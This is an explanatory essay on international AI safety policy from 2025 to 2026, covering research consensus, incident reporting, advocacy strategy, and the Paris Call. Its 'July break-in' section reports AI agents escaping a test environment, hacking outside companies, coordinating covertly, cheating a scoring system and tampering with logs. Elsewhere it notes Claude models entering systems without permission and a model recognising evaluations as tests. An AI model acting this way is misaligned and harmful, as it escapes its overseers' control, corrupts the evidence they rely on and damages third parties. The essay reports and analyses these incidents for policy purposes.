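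The term "consensus" also needs some qualification. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three of the best-known advocates of AI safety, helped to steer both editions. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S.", is not listed in either. The 2026 contributors reported a high level of agreement but acknowledged that they did not all agree on how to rank the research objectives, which makes the document less helpful to a funder with a limited budget than its title suggests.

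### Why rivals might share safety research

The case for cooperation rests on what the contributors call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft, but they share safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying and neither gains much by keeping the lesson secret. Companies and countries are reluctant to share research that makes AI more capable, since it brings them customers or military advantage. They have less reason to withhold a better test for dangerous behaviour, because it gives them little edge over rivals and an accident or attack anywhere could hurt them all. The 2026 edition adds nuclear energy and the space shuttle as examples of technologies that high-profile accidents set back.

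IMDA, the Singaporean regulator that helped organise the meetings, offers the more practical argument that countries can make better use of limited resources for safety research by working together.

Risk thresholds, risk management standards and ways to verify that others are keeping their promises all fit the argument well, but other subjects do not. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues themselves warn that methods for overseeing very capable systems could help companies build models beyond what people can reliably monitor. A harder test of hacking ability helps defenders, but it can also show a developer how to make a model better at hacking. The contributors say only that safety research is "often" an area of mutual interest, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover a good deal of work in AI.

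### From a research priority to a reporting system

One priority in the 2026 edition is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents in which attackers used AI. The contributors compare it with the way aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. They cite Anthropic, which detected and blocked a September 2025 attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models, then voluntarily published an account. A reporting system would also have to work for companies that would rather keep quiet.

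A company would first have to notice the incident by monitoring how customers use its models. The contributors concede that this is difficult, because attackers can spread their work over several accounts and security researchers can look like attackers. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, the developer may see nothing. The company would then need to keep records of the incident and share them quickly enough for others to defend themselves.

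Governments would have to define a serious incident and decide whether a blocked attempt counts. They would also need to choose who receives the reports, set deadlines, and give companies some protection for what they disclose, because a company that expects a lawsuit will report as little as it can. Sharing reports across borders would be harder. A good report of an attack partly explains how to repeat it, and the United States and China would both be reluctant to send each other details of an unfixed weakness. Governments might have to limit a first scheme to summaries sent after the repair, which would be safer but less useful in an emergency.

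Parts of an incident-reporting system already exist. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Singapore has pressed for international incident reporting. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reported that a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had named it as a subject on which countries with different rules could agree.

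A month later, on 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong wanted countries and companies to share lessons from serious incidents more systematically. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) describes a scheme open to whoever is interested, which would begin with a "practical and flexible approach".

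Wong's proposal is the clearest case of an idea in the Consensus reaching heads of government. But Singapore organised the Consensus and proposed the pilot, so the Consensus may reflect Singapore's policy as much as influence it. A pilot for interested parties would also not constrain companies or countries that chose not to join.

### What has changed as a result?

The influence of the International AI Safety Report is easiest to see in vocabulary. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report that described the evidence dilemma in almost the same terms, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This brought the idea to every UN member state days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. But the similar wording is weaker evidence than it seems that the panel adopted the idea independently, because Bengio also co-chairs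 the panel.

Effects on funding, standards and law are harder to establish. A year after the first Consensus, its contributors said they still hoped it would influence research funding, and that investment in capabilities continued to outpace investment in safety. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions an example of the joint technical work they want, a test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes of whether AI agents could do routine work without leaking data. But both institutes already belonged to the international network and might well have run the test without the Consensus.

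The number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, and a few jurisdictions began to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. The Report recorded both developments, but the Seoul commitments are a likelier cause of the first than the Report, and legislators had their own reasons for the second.

Critics of the strategy object that agreement on research binds nobody, and the 2026 contributors largely agree. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science on sexual abuse images, for instance, comparatively mature. Developers know how to filter abusive material out of training data, but the field lacks common standards and companies that apply them, which another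 research agenda would do little to change.

For other problems, the research is missing. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its normal behavior. A law requiring safety tests would achieve little if models behaved well only during the tests. Regulators also cannot yet require open-weight models to permanently "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The November 2025 update cites research that reversed unlearning techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. Scientific cooperation is most useful for problems like these, and it has to begin years before a government wants to legislate.

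Singapore now wants more than research. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan thought it too late to ask for a pause but called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards. Scientists need something similar for their own work, because companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models and have commercial reasons to keep it private. The 2026 contributors ask policymakers to set up reporting systems that would make more of it available. If companies will not share it voluntarily, governments may have to adopt some binding rules, such as mandatory reporting, before they have the evidence to justify others.

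## How should advocates work when governments are not interested?

Mandatory reporting requires legislation, which few governments were willing to pass after Paris. In November 2025, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, which describes three options for advocates. They can try to make governments care more, directly or through public pressure. They can accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving something governments already want. Or they can prepare for a policy window, a short period in which events make a previously unpopular policy possible. She thought the movement would ideally do all three at once.

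### Telling lawmakers plainly

Gabriel Alfour thinks advocates have mostly been too timid. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan, in which the campaign group ControlAI tells politicians that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers and voters have never heard this, but that other policy organisations behave as if people had heard it and needed persuading, so they worry about respectability and soften their message. ControlAI reaches the public through adverts and politicians through unsolicited emails, then tells them about the risk.

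Before ControlAI began its campaign, many experts warned it that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and some advised it to stick to current issues. In just over a year, it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign.

The experts were clearly too pessimistic about what lawmakers would listen to. But the figures include no comparison with a milder message, so they can't show that plain speaking works better. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. Politicians also risk little by supporting a campaign, and the figures don't show that anyone changed a vote or that the government changed a policy.

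A second effort to raise interest enlisted prominent people. On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that states or companies agree must never be allowed. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at launch, including ten Nobel laureates, and asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They suggested possible red lines, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission or AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments, which made it easier to collect signatures and postponed the hardest negotiation.

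### Does the warning feed the race?

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that stressing AI's power feeds the race to build it, an objection that applies to both campaigns. A leader who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may decide that his own country should build it first.

One reply is that the race would have happened without the warnings. In Paris, Vance dismissed talk of safety and still wanted America to win, and investors had ordinary commercial reasons to put up hundreds of billions. Another reply is that the warning, properly understood, removes the reason to race, because if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing. Alfour's campaign also pairs its warning with a demand for binding regulation, which gives worried politicians an alternative to racing.

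The second reply works only if leaders believe both that AI will be powerful and that it will escape control, and they can easily believe the first without the second. The US order that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, shortly before the Evian summit, looks like the response of a government that had accepted the first. But the order also slowed a release, which we would not expect from a government that was simply racing to develop AI.

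### Shared goals, and the move from "safety" to "security"

Whittlestone gave three examples of policies that could appeal to governments with other priorities. Governments could fund technologies that protect against AI risks, such as AI-assisted vaccine development, which would help against engineered pathogens and also suit ministers who want growth. They could improve their ability to monitor AI, as the UK's institute does, which helps them spot useful applications as well as threats. They could also prepare for a crisis, such as a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks on infrastructure, whatever they think of more extreme risks.

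She added the condition that the policy must "genuinely" serve the other goal, and said advocates should not "shoehorn in" safety measures under false pretences. For instance, it would be dishonest to promote a licensing scheme as a boost to industry while expecting it to slow industry down. An official who discovers the pretext is also unlikely to trust the advocates' next proposal.

Britain has gone furthest in recasting safety as security. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they tied it to security, which every government accepts as its job, and its work on frontier models continued. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada's body is still called a safety institute,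 but the difference in names does not seem to have hindered cooperation.

Ministers also said in 2025 that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which the Bletchley signatories had considered part of AI safety or closely related to it. Loss of control is still included, but it fits awkwardly under security because security officials are used to looking for a hostile person or state, and there may be no enemy behind a system that its developers can no longer control.

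Framing AI safety as a security issue also brings rivalry and secrecy. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers listed cooperation on testing advanced models alongside joint development of AI for defence. For cyberattacks and weapons, the shared goal is real and Whittlestone's condition is easy to meet. Advocates who care most about international limits on frontier AI have more reason to worry about the rivalry and secrecy.

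### Preparing for a disaster

Some advocates doubt that persuasion or shared goals will ever be enough. They think governments and companies feel enough pressure to mention safety but not enough to act on it, and they call the resulting token gestures "safety washing". They often cite the trust and safety paragraph in the 2025 Paris statement as an example.

On this view, too many groups find AI safety inconvenient, including politicians, AI companies, open-source developers, and campaigners who compete for the same money and attention. A coalition big enough to beat them would be slow and have to compromise, and small wins would not add up in time if AI develops quickly. Advocates should therefore plan mainly for a disaster. An attack using AI, for example, could unite security officials and a frightened public and make politicians feel they had to act. Mass unemployment might do the same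 but help advocates less, because campaigners for jobs could regard catastrophic risk as a distraction. Either opportunity might be brief, so advocates would need to write their plans beforehand.

This depends heavily on AI developing fast. Not all advocates expect it to, and slow coalition-building looks much better if there are decades left. Frightened governments can also choose bad policies. In Whittlestone's more modest version, an "incident" could be a stunning new capability as well as a failure, and advocates would draft blueprints for regulation and carry on with the other work while they wait.

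She also admitted that following all three paths would be "a long shot for any one individual or organisation", and hoped that groups would divide the work. That is difficult because the approaches can interfere with each other. A lawmaker who has just heard from ControlAI about extinction may be suspicious when the next visitor presents model testing as routine security. Alfour, by contrast, thinks the second visitor's caution is the problem. Other advocates complain that the movement has little experience of political fights and has financial and personal ties to the companies it wants to restrain.

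### The July break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause model training.

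Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a hack by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the hack, which lasted several days. About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring system accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

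In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. It was much smaller than the disaster some advocates had in mind, but it was the kind of incident Whittlestone had told them to prepare for. It also showed that safety and security can be hard to separate, because the agents had broken into other companies' systems and escaped their developer's control in the same week.

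Advocates were only partly ready. METR had people inside OpenAI within weeks, which would have been difficult without existing contacts, but it proposed independent investigations of such incidents only afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would establish: which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepted that a full investigation could take months and suggested a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

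A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", organised by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by a later count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter as companies.

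The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so, arguing that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This request is preparation for a policy window. It is also a partial answer to the race objection, because the people asking for coordination took AI's power very seriously.

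The break-in and the letter came too late to explain the change in American policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting frontier models, and had made OpenAI postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access.

### What officials gave as their reasons

The link is much clearer in the international response. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at launch, as did the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and that scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development.

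They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. The signatories included Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and other countries with no leading AI company. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that the US, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch, but cautioned that a missing signature did not mean opposition. Britain's absence shows the limits of ControlAI's figures, because the support of 112 lawmakers had not been enough to get their government to sign at launch.

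Two days later, the UN Security Council discussed AI at France's request. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for Le Grand Continent, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the request by citing the OpenAI break-in and a series of incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot also described Hugging Face as Franco-American, which may also have influenced the request, though he did not give it as a reason.

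Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the company heads' calls but thought them far too weak. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut non-compliant companies out of its market.

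On 29 September, a week after that speech, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump evidently objected to international control, but not to every promise about safety.

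### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting, mostly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control as risks. Twenty-one months earlier, signatories in Paris had promised to keep addressing only risks to information integrity. Macron said that AI was advancing very fast and that its real risks to collective security were already visible. He did not name an incident in his public message, but the signatories listed the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control among the efforts they were building on, which documents an indirect connection to the events of July.

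The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository of methods.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.
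- **Warning.** They will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Many of the commitments are weakly worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". They set no deadlines. The firmest promise is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but it has force only in countries that have such standards.

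The lists of signatories differ. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the British prime minister joined the meeting and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but does not mention a signature, so the Dutch list is the only evidence that Britain signed. The wording also differs slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the urgent needs, but the Canadian copy does not.

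*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Even nine countries is a small group compared with the 58 that endorsed the 2025 statement, but the countries that signed the Paris Call agreed to considerably more.

### Sign, or hold out?

Safety organisations disagreed about the Paris Call. LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI and AI Safety Connect signed it. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said it was too weak.

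The split is surprising because CeSIA and AI Safety Connect had wanted the same things seven weeks earlier. Together with The Future Society, they issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* during the UN meetings. The three organisations wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems, until it could be done safely. The table compares their demands with what the signatories accepted in Paris.

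| Demand in September | Paris Call in November |
|---|---|
| A common, independently verified threshold for recursive self-improvement | No shared threshold |
| An independent authority with power to enforce rules | Compliance with standards set or recognised by national authorities |
| Auditors who decide what to test and can publish freely | Developers support outside evaluation where appropriate |
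| Swift, public incident reports and an international capacity to respond | Signatories will share information and consider a cooperation mechanism |

CeSIA's verdict is fair when measured against those demands. Barrot's article has further evidence for holding out, though he did not use it that way. He pointed out that the summer's incidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to secure their models better. Another promise may not prevent the next break-in either, and it may let governments say they have dealt with the problem, which critics call safety washing.

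The case for signing is that voluntary commitments can be a first step towards binding ones. After Seoul, companies wrote safety frameworks, and a few jurisdictions then began to turn such practices into law. The Paris signatories still have to design their common framework, and organisations that signed may have a better chance of influencing it. They can also still ask for more, as AI Safety Connect's record shows. But a safety organisation that signs gives up some of its own credibility to support the text, and that trade is reasonable only if governments go on to write the missing rules.

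So far they have mostly added declarations. Ministers met again at a UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, where Finland's minister said participants had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as principles for "responsible development". Google joined both this agreement and the commitments in Washington, so its absence from Paris was probably not an objection to voluntary pledges in general.
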